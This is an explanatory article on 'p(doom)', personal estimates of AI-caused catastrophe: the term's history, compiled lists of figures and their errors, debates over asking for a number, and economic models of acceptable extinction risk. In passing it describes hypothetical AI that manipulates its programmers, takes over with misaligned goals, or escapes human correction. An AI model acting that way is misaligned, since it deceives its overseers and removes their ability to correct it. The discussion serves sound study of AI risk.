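# P(doom): single-number estimates of AI catastrophe and the appeal of confident predictions

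## What p(doom) means and how the question spread

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People usually answer the question "What's your p(doom)?" with a percentage. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Many people equate "doom" with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but speakers differ over what else they count. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) defines p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines it more dismissively, as a "pseudo-scientific" way of expressing how strongly one believes that AI will kill everybody. Both definitions treat the number as a statement of belief rather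 than a measurement.

### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) estimate is a subjective probability. Suppose a woman leaves a job interview thinking she has a 60% chance of an offer. She bases that number on how the conversation went, how many others applied and how such interviews have gone for her before, not on a count of offers from repeating the same interview. A friend with the same information might say 40% without either of them making an arithmetic mistake. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* applies the idea to AI, noting that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom followed in 20% of past cases. The word "doom" also does not imply that the outcome is fixed, since someone at 20% thinks the catastrophe is four times as likely not to happen as to happen.

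Many statements about AI risk are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 10% chance that her train is canceled. She puts her chance of being late at 90% if it is canceled and 5% if it runs. Her overall chance of being late is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%. She could correctly answer "How likely are you to be late?" with either 90% or 13.5%, depending on whether the person asking assumes the train is canceled.

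With p(doom) the usual condition is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Written out, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(doom) = P(doom | superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(doom | no superintelligence) × P(no superintelligence)

Someone might think doom is 40% likely if a company builds superintelligence this century, 1% likely if nobody does, and that there is a 50% chance of it being built. Their overall estimate is then 20.5%, but they could truthfully give their p(doom) as either 40% or about 20%, depending on whether they assume superintelligence gets built. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends distinguishing at least between the chance of doom if superintelligence arrives soon through present techniques and the overall chance of doom. The overall figure combines two different questions, how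 hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will go about it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred mornings and it rains on about seventy of those days, she is well calibrated. If it rains on only fifty, she was too confident of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration is hard to apply to p(doom) because it is measured over many forecasts, whereas a p(doom) is one forecast about one event, and if that event were extinction, nobody would be left to score it.

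### From a forum comment to an interview question

The earliest known uses of the term are comments by a programmer, Tim Tyler, on LessWrong, an online forum whose members try to apply probability theory to everyday reasoning. In May 2009, under a post called "This Failing Earth", Tyler wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". He was referring to the end of the world in general. He pointed to the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic gauge of danger, which by his account had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years, and to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had got people's attention by mentioning a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*. Tyler guessed that the cause was marketing, writing that "Doom sells".

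By 2010 he was using the term about AI. In an argument over the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" might do better than to consult an organization that wanted their dollars to save the world. He added that such a group would tend to attract the people who were already most convinced that the risk was high. One of these comments received a score of minus four. The first person known to have written "p(doom)" was therefore a skeptic, who already suspected that high estimates bring attention and money.

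The next known use comes eleven years later, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), part of a series known as the 2021 MIRI conversations. It is the log of a text chat on 6 November 2021 between Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They were discussing a hypothetical case in which an AI system under development starts trying to manipulate people while its programmers are still debating whether to let it trade stocks. Shah could see how this might end in existential catastrophe if the programmers dismissed the warning sign. He remarked in parentheses that whether they would was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that a disagreement about the overall risk might depend on it.

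No use of the phrase between Tyler's and Shah's has come to light, and nothing shows that Shah got it from Tyler. Shah did not define it and Yudkowsky did not ask what it meant, so people around them may already have been using it in private. Or Shah may have come up with it on the spot, since anyone familiar with the notation could write "p(doom)" and expect to be understood.

Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, did not coin the term, though some people have assumed he did, and he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines" (guesses at when human-level AI will arrive) at parties, only for them to take up p(doom) instead. A LessWrong user called Orthonormal answered that Yudkowsky had brought this on himself with "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 post that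 described humanity's odds of survival as remote. Yudkowsky replied that the post never gave an absolute number. The post may have helped spread the phrase but cannot have started it, because Shah's remark came five months earlier.

The question spread more widely in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and prominent researchers began to warn about AI in public. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no probability, but many people were already giving their own. The philosopher Eisikovits (2023), who thought the anxiety overblown, wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been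 offering "P(doom)" predictions for months.

On 6 December 2023, *The New York Times* published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", an article by its technology columnist Kevin Roose that introduced the term to a general readership. The same day in Washington, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a closed forum on AI by asking everyone present for their p(doom). *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) gives the subject of the meeting as long-term risk and the prevention of doomsday scenarios. "It was kind of surreal," one participant told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one.

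A day later the term was still new enough to need explaining, and its scale was easy to confuse. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) presented it as tech slang for a score out of 100, then gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on a scale of 0 to 100, but one in 20 on the scale of 0 to 1 that mathematicians use.

Levin, an executive at an AI startup, writes in the first-person column *The doom scale* that the question comes up again and again at San Francisco house parties, "like throwing out a comment about the weather". At one party, a guest says 35. She reports that another guest, a researcher at a large AI company, is at around 60 and has just bought a Tesla, and she wonders aloud whether he believes his own number. When asked, Levin first wants to know what counts as the end, then says "maybe twenty" and attributes this to being an optimist by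 nature. This is one person's account of one social circle, but it suggests that exchanging numbers can require little of the people doing it, and Levin writes that everyone in the room understood this.

Interviewers also took up the question. The podcaster Lex Fridman raised it with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in June 2025, and offered about 10% as his own answer. Liron Shapira made "What's your P(Doom)?" both a recurring segment and the tagline of *Doom Debates!*, a podcast that has run since 2024 and has 167 episodes. Shapira regards the answer as a quick way to find out where a guest stands, though the segment with an OpenAI employee known as Roon, in December 2024, took 24 minutes, going by the timestamps in MyPodcastData's listing of the show. In another episode, Shapira opens with a "P(Doom) Reveal", and the guest, Liam Robins, moves from 3% to 8% by the end. That change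 nearly triples his odds of doom, from about 1:32 to about 1:11.5.

### Three meanings of certainty

People who complain that p(doom) figures are too certain, or who admire them for it, can have quite different things in mind.

One is an extreme probability, a figure close to 0% or 100%, which means the speaker is nearly sure how things will turn out. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01% in 2024. They are about equally certain in this sense, though they predict opposite outcomes.

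Before he appeared on *Doom Debates!*, Robins published an essay titled "My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why." Two decimal places suggest a measurement, but it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 3.38% from 3.5%. The LessWrong post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread advises most people to say "somewhere between X and Y" instead, unless they have reason to trust their calibration more finely than that. People who give exact figures may still be willing to revise them. Robins more than doubled his during a conversation.

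The last is a confident manner, in which the speaker uses a flat tone, doesn't hedge, and won't reconsider. People can state any probability this way. They will say firmly that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no argument will change their estimate, although 50% is as unsure as one can be about the toss. They might also say 50% for an election between two strangers in a town they have never heard of, but one newspaper article would change that estimate.

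A researcher who says "It's 10%, I have thought about this for years and I won't be talked out of it" is therefore confidently giving an exact figure, but that figure puts the odds at nine to one against a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a similar estimate of 10% to 20%, but tentatively. In the CNN interview that Scribner quotes, he added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun has also called any guess a wild one, and he gives no exact figure, but he still insists that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People can also be firm about a wide range. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover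 under 10% or over 90%.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence about the appeal of confident predictions. An experiment in which listeners prefer an assured tone does not show that they prefer 99% to 10%, and people who like exact figures could favor "12%" as much as "98%". The distinction also affects how people interpret an estimate. Inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while almost nobody outside would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug. The phrase reached the general news in September 2026, after a researcher's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views.

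## Who has stated a number, and how the lists are made

Reporters covering the story in September 2026 mostly used old numbers. Axios repeated the 25% that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given a year earlier, and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, which dates from at least March 2024. Such figures usually start as answers to interviewers. Many readers then see them in lists that other people have compiled, often with the wording changed.

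### What the speakers said

Amodei has given two figures and worded the bad outcome differently each time. In July 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). On 17 September 2025, at a summit in Washington, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked for his p(doom). *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that he replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between.

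Neither answer, as reported, defines going badly, and other people supplied their own definitions. Axios' reporter explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took Amodei to mean existential risks but also badly misused AI and threats to societal systems. Windows Central, a technology news site, described the same figure as the chance "of AI dooming us all". Someone could consistently give the broader set of outcomes in the TechRadar article a 25% chance and human extinction a 5% chance.

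Musk's 20% is the top of the range in Wikipedia's table, which lists him at about 10–20%. An older copy of the table has 10–30%, but Scribner reported his estimate as "around 20%". In July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4, Musk gave no number. He said the outcome would "most likely" be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Sundar Pichai also gave no number when Lex Fridman asked him about p(doom) in June 2025. Axios quotes him as "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", though he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

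Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has avoided giving a percentage more than once. In MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an October 2025 interview with Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". *Sam Altman sull'intelligenza artificiale, rischio estinzione molto basso ma senza percentuali* (Manzione, 2026) reports that in Washington the following July he described the chance of extinction as very low and again gave no figure. The two answers are compatible, since a 1% chance of extinction is low but still serious. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) put the refusal in its headline.

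Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a similar answer in February 2024 on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, saying that the risk was worth "researching really carefully". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, had been more forthcoming on the same show, putting her p(doom) at about 15%. Her interview was mainly about how her agency was regulating technology companies. The episode, *Personalized GPTs Are Here*, came out on 10 November 2023, almost a month before the newspaper introduced the term to its general readers.

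Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the concern about AI catastrophe entirely. In June 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", then repeated the case to a colleague in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), he called the alarm "atechnical, ascientific" and likened it to the Salem witch trials, but he gave no probability in those remarks. He now sits on the US president's council of science and technology advisers. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, he discusses who will bear the costs of AI and whether institutions can absorb the disruption.

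### The two main lists

Volunteers maintain the table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom). On 5 December 2026 it listed 39 people alphabetically, including company heads, academics, a live streamer and both hosts of *Hard Fork*. The table has columns for a percentage, a date, a line about the person and a reference, but nine rows have no date. Editors put definitions and conditions in footnotes, so readers who scan only the percentages will miss them.

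The other list belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In May 2026 PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ran from the highest estimate to the lowest, with Roman Yampolskiy at the top. An earlier version opened with Yann LeCun. The list includes individual estimates, survey averages, such as the mean answer of 44 AI safety researchers in 2021, and familiar dangers, such as Russian roulette. Ten trigger pulls come between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. With six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the probability of death is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. A single pull, with a probability of 1/6, or about 17%, comes between Amodei and Khan.

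These comparisons make the numbers vivid, but they also make them look more alike than they are. Everyone agrees on what happens, and when, if a loaded chamber comes up in Russian roulette. The shark attack entry at the bottom of the list is a yearly risk, while many of the people listed above it gave estimates with no time limit.

In an introductory note to its list, PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, which "makes comparing a bit difficult". It counts as doom an AI takeover, an AI-caused nuclear war, or a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. PauseAI is also open about its purpose. The list includes its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with the remark that his remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", and an appeal to join follows the last entry. Some job titles were out of date by May 2026, when Khan was still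 listed as "head of FTC" and LeCun as working at Meta, though both had left.

### From a remark to a percentage

The table below sets some of the original statements beside Wikipedia's entries as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Person | What they said | Wikipedia's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | "maybe 10% or 20%" (July 2023); 25% (September 2025) | 10–25%, September 2025 |
| Sam Altman | "Big enough to take seriously" (October 2025) | >0%, October 2025 |
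| Demis Hassabis | "Worth researching really carefully" (February 2024) | >0%, February 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | <0.01%, April 2024 |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (May 2011) | about 5–50%, May 2025 |
| Lina Khan | About 15% (November 2023) | about 15%, no date |
| Marc Andreessen | Dismissed the risk, without a figure (June 2023) | 0%, June 2024 |

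LeCun's often-repeated "under 0.01%" appears to be a translation of his remark about the asteroid, which both lists carry as a note. Converting that remark into a percentage requires assuming how likely the asteroid is and over what period. The chance over a century is about a hundred times the chance in a single year, so two careful compilers could arrive at very different ceilings. Neither list includes a calculation. LeCun's more recent comparison, with a nuclear holocaust, would give a much higher ceiling to anyone who thinks nuclear war is much more likely than a fatal asteroid.

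The entries for Altman and Hassabis are accurate but give almost no information. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion and someone who thinks it is 99% could both answer "over 0%", yet in a column of percentages it looks like a low estimate. Wikipedia's editors also treat such answers inconsistently. Pichai likewise answered in words but has no row, though Fridman, who gave a number in the same conversation, does.

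The table omits more of what Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said. In 2011, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* (2017), a LessWrong user emailed him a list of questions, including how likely negative consequences were "as a result of badly done AI", with "negative" meaning human extinction. Legg said it depended on definitions, because extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he answered "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave the two figures to illustrate how little he knew, but the table presents them as the ends of a range and omits the condition that the AI is badly done.

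The table's date for the Q&A is fourteen years too late. Wikipedia's reference dates the Q&A to 17 May 2011, but the table uses 23 May 2025, the day an editor retrieved it. Andreessen's row has the same mistake. His 0% is dated 19 June 2024, the day someone looked up the cited *New Yorker* article, which was published in March.

Other ranges combine answers from different occasions. Amodei's 10–25% joins two statements made more than two years apart, so he may have raised a fairly firm estimate, though the range makes it look like a single uncertain one. Yampolskiy's row gives 99.9%–99.999999%, which takes humanity's chance of escape from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. He posted the higher figure on X in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list, so he was apparently responding to a list that included him.

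Compilers also drop qualifications and miss updates. In the earlier version of its list, PauseAI noted that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover", but the note was gone by May 2026. Wikipedia's entry for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano still dates from 2023, although he gave new figures in a lecture that Wilkins (2026) covered in November in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

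AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, uses a more careful format that records the exact event, the year and the source for each estimate. Its two entries for the philosopher Toby Ord are a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century. Wikipedia lists only one figure for him, 10%, with the date of a 2023 news article, though the figure was in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*.

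### How reporters and researchers reuse them

In September 2026 Scribner told Axios' readers that the odds of doom depend on whom you ask, and linked the word "depend" to PauseAI's list. He linked to LeCun's original post and the transcript of Geoffrey Hinton's interview, but for Musk and Amodei he linked to a LinkedIn post by VandeHei about an Axios column. In *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, the environmental group Globaia also sends readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for compiled estimates, but it is more careful with dates. It declines to convert one survey's 10% into a yearly risk because the survey set no deadline. Pause IA, PauseAI's French counterpart, republished the list as *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking of scientists by title, though it includes a blogger, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Meindertsma.

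Economists have also cited these figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. They take the estimates in their table from PauseAI's list, but they say p(doom) typically means human extinction within this century, which is narrower than PauseAI's definition. They give LeCun's estimate as under 0.01% in the table and as "a confident 0%" in the text.

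Under the rules of probability, someone who puts the chance of doom at exactly zero has to stay there whatever the evidence. But someone who starts at one in 10,000, and then sees evidence a thousand times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't, should move to about 9%.

They also credit Altman, Amodei and Musk with an estimate of about 10–25%, but Altman isn't on PauseAI's list or in their own table, and he has repeatedly declined to give a number. A footnote adds that Legg "quotes 5-50%" and gives his current title, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. The present tense and the title make a noncommittal answer from 2011 look like a senior executive's current view.

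They then split each estimate into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom can come about through either of the last two:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To match LeCun's entry, they set p₁ at 0.5 and the other three at 0.01, which gives 0.00995%. They warn that these values are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. Many other combinations would match it equally well, so readers can't tell from the table why LeCun is unworried. This hardly weakens their main argument, because they make no prediction of their own and find that even a small risk would justify large spending on safety.

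### Who ends up on a list

Even a list with every quotation and date correct would be a poor guide to what experts think. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers put doom at 50% or more. If reporters quote one in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest, the list will have ten high estimates and nine lower ones. Just over half of the estimates on the list would be high, even though only a tenth of the researchers hold such views.

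Something like this has probably happened on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 39 people in its table, a third, give figures of 50% or more. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century at 14.4% on average, with a median of 5%. If more than 28.8% of them had answered 50% or more, those answers alone would have pushed the average above 14.4%, so the table has a larger share of high estimates than the survey could have had. The comparison is rough because the people in the table were answering various questions, and the overrepresented pessimists could still be right.

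Some people are listed because they gave a striking number. Others, such as Khan, whose work was competition law and consumer protection, had a public role that led interviewers to ask. People who ask the question professionally also appear, including Fridman and the two *Hard Fork* hosts. Appearances on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates!* account for four more people, including Buterin and the live streamer known as Destiny. A researcher who has never spoken to a journalist, or who thinks the question too vague to answer, will usually be missing. The LessWrong user who wrote to Legg in 2011 told other users that he had no "well-defined selection algorithm" and was writing to everyone who was famous and anyone he could find by searching for certain keywords.

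## The case for asking people for a number

Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests on *Doom Debates!* for their P(doom), makes a modest case for the question. He grants that if nearly everyone put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 90%, asking would have little point, and arguing over 30% or 70% would waste a conversation. But by his count more than a third of his guests don't give an answer in that range. Some dispute putting a probability on such an event at all, and others say something like 0.1%, which strikes him as crazy. His own estimate is in the middle, as the title of *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* indicates. Shapira thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of information, but an important one. He learns whether a guest is in that broad middle or confident one way or the other, and he finds that guests' views on policy often follow from this.

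A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has probability q, the average information is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). With a third of guests outside the range, that comes to 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is about right for his show. If only one person in a hundred were outside it, the answer would average 0.08 bits, and the question would be nearly useless. The question's value therefore depends a good deal on who is asked. At Levin's San Francisco party, for example, the figures that came up were 20, 35 and 60, all inside the range.

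### Tegmark and Ball

Shapira's main example is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate he hosted on whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted the ban. Ball, who had helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, opposed it. Shapira asked for their numbers after more than an hour of discussion, much of it about whether drug regulation was a good model for AI. Ball said "0.01% or something like that", and Tegmark said over 90%. In his recap, Shapira called their policies "totally downstream" of these estimates and predicted that if both men moved to 25% or 40%, they would propose very similar policies.

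The gap is large enough to matter. If a ban removed the whole risk, it would prevent 9,000 times as much expected harm on Tegmark's estimate as on Ball's. But Ball had already named a different crux, the downsides of requiring companies to get permission in advance. He thought licensing could make AI less safe as well as slow innovation. He also thought it would increase the chance of his own nightmare, a society in which a small group controls the technology and most people have little power. A higher p(doom) would not by itself persuade someone with those beliefs to support licensing.

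Ball also said he wouldn't worry about a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to clear every one. He feared a wider panel that would block useful models over lost jobs. His low estimate explains why he thinks the narrow law would be harmless, but his objection to the wider panel depends more on how he expects regulators to behave.

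The two men were also estimating slightly different things. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a fuller transcript of the debate, Shapira asked what would happen over ten years with no further regulation. Ball estimated the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark estimated the chance "that we lose control", which people might survive. Tegmark later stressed that his figure assumed no regulation, and said he was quite optimistic because he expected both China and the United States to forbid uncontrolled superintelligence, so his overall estimate must be lower than 90%, perhaps much lower.

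So the example supports a weaker claim than Shapira's. The numbers quickly revealed a disagreement that was still half hidden after an hour of talk about drug trials, but they don't show that the disagreement over policy came from the estimates. People who distrust regulation may find it easier to believe the risk is low. One bit would not have been enough here either, because Tegmark and Ball are both outside the 10–90% range, and a listener who knew only that would have put them in the same group.

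Some policies don't depend on the number. When Shapira debated Liam Robins, whose estimate ended at 8%, they discussed measures that would appeal to people at every level of p(doom).

### Which conversation to have next

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a blog post, treats a person's estimate as a way of deciding what to discuss with them. The author, who puts the risk at about 80%, describes asking someone who works on making AI more capable at a leading company. If the answer is under 1%, the author assumes the person probably hasn't met the arguments, and explains them. If it is 80%, they can skip the explanation and discuss what someone in that job ought to do. Either answer leads naturally to "why?", and the author cares far more about the reasons than about whether the person is well calibrated.

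The author's own figure of 80% shows what that follow-up can reveal. Most of the remaining 20% depends on the US government making sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Someone else might say 80% because they think there is a one-in-five chance that the technical problem turns out to be easy. They would want quite different policies from the US government, despite giving the same number.

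The assumption about people under 1% is shakier, though there is some evidence for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that disagreement partly follows exposure to the main safety arguments, according to Growiec and Prettner. But people who are already worried are more likely to look for those arguments, so exposure may be a result of concern as well as a cause. Ball, whose estimate is 0.01%, is an obvious counterexample. He has listened to Tegmark make the case at length and answered it, so he doesn't need an introduction to the subject.

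The post argues only that two people who both know the basics gain little from discussing p(doom) and would do better to discuss how the world might survive, and that the term isn't worth spreading.

### Why not just say "worried"?

People who defend asking for a number often point out that words are even vaguer. An AI researcher might call the risk "high", but a climate scientist might say the same about climate change, and a listener can't tell from the word whether the researcher expects AI to kill their children. Some researchers who think catastrophe is more likely than not rarely mention it, perhaps because they have said it many times already or don't want to sound like propagandists. Asking them for a number makes that view harder to leave out.

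In the debate, Ball said that nobody intellectually honest could put the risk at zero, and Tegmark would presumably agree. If Shapira hadn't asked for numbers, both men could have told him that they couldn't rule out catastrophe, and he wouldn't have learned how likely each thought it was. Sam Altman's answers in words also leave it unclear how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

Numbers are ambiguous too when speakers mean different things by "doom", as *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues. Defenders of numerical estimates reply that speakers can define the outcome when giving the number, for example as everyone dying within a generation of the arrival of superintelligence.

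### From a probability to a decision

Numbers also have a practical use, because people weighing a risk against the cost of reducing it need some idea of how large the risk is. On the simplest account, a precaution is worth taking if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the precaution's cost.

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a short example. Timothy Gowers is a mathematician who agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced that he was giving up mathematical research just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Taking this as a tenth of a percentage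 point, and the world's population as about 8.3 billion, the sum is

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

"In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians' work makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves everybody.

This calculation depends on the size of the cut in risk, not on anyone's p(doom). A cut from 30% to 29.9% saves as many expected lives as a cut from 1% to 0.9%. The starting figure only limits how large the cut can be. If Ball is right about 0.01%, removing the risk entirely would save about 830,000 expected lives, a tenth of Gowers's total. Gowers assumes the size of the cut only hypothetically, and Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to do far more than mathematicians can, at least in the short term.

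Gowers admits that he doesn't know how worried to be, and that he had avoided the subject partly for fear of where it might lead. He wonders whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Believing a number like that would oblige him to act in a way that being worried evidently had not.

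### How much risk is worth accepting?

Economists have asked instead how high the chance of extinction could be before the benefits of AI stopped being worth the risk. The best-known version of this analysis is *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The figures here are from the 2023 working paper.

Jones first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as society runs it, with the same small chance each year of killing everyone. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

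δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Standard estimates value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ.

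At a yearly risk of 1%, that limit is 10, so society should run AI for a while. At 2%, it is 5, which v already exceeds, so society should never start.

How long "a while" lasts depends on γ, a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4%.

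In his second model the danger comes all at once, when society adopts AI. If U₀ is total expected well-being without AI and U₁ is the total with AI that turns out safe, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ)U₁ is greater than U₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Growiec and Prettner use the same formula as Jones for the danger that an AI with the wrong goals takes over and humanity dies out immediately. Jones assumes that AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, while Growiec and Prettner assume a rise from 1.75% to 30% and discount future well-being by 3% a year.

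| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | Jones | Jones, if AI also halves death rates | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ceiling on well-being) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The ceiling explains most of the drop down each column. Under Jones's assumptions with γ at 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited money could give them. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a risk of at most one in seven if incomes would otherwise stay flat, and about 7% given the growth people can expect anyway. This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, so Jones's cutoffs rise a lot when he assumes that AI also raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

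Growiec and Prettner regard a γ of 1.5 as realistic, so 0.28% is their main result. They also find that society should accept an AI that is certain to cause extinction if the extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. They calculate that if nobody can stop AI development, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even with γ at 1.

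Their main result depends heavily on an easily missed assumption about how much people consume. They measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. They appear to have divided annual income in dollars by a survival threshold of one dollar. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Using Jones's value in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the largest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. A society that believed the chance of doom was 10% should therefore refuse the gamble under their value but take it under Jones's.

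Both models also leave out things that many people care about. Jones notes that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse. He also does not include the option of waiting until AI is safer.

Neither paper establishes what the risk is. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and Growiec and Prettner call estimating p(doom) "a daunting task". Yet in Jones's first model, when γ is 1, the best decision at a 1% yearly risk is the opposite of the best decision at 2%. Over 40 years, those risks amount to a 33% and a 55% chance of extinction. Both figures fall within Shapira's middle range, so his one bit would not help with that decision.

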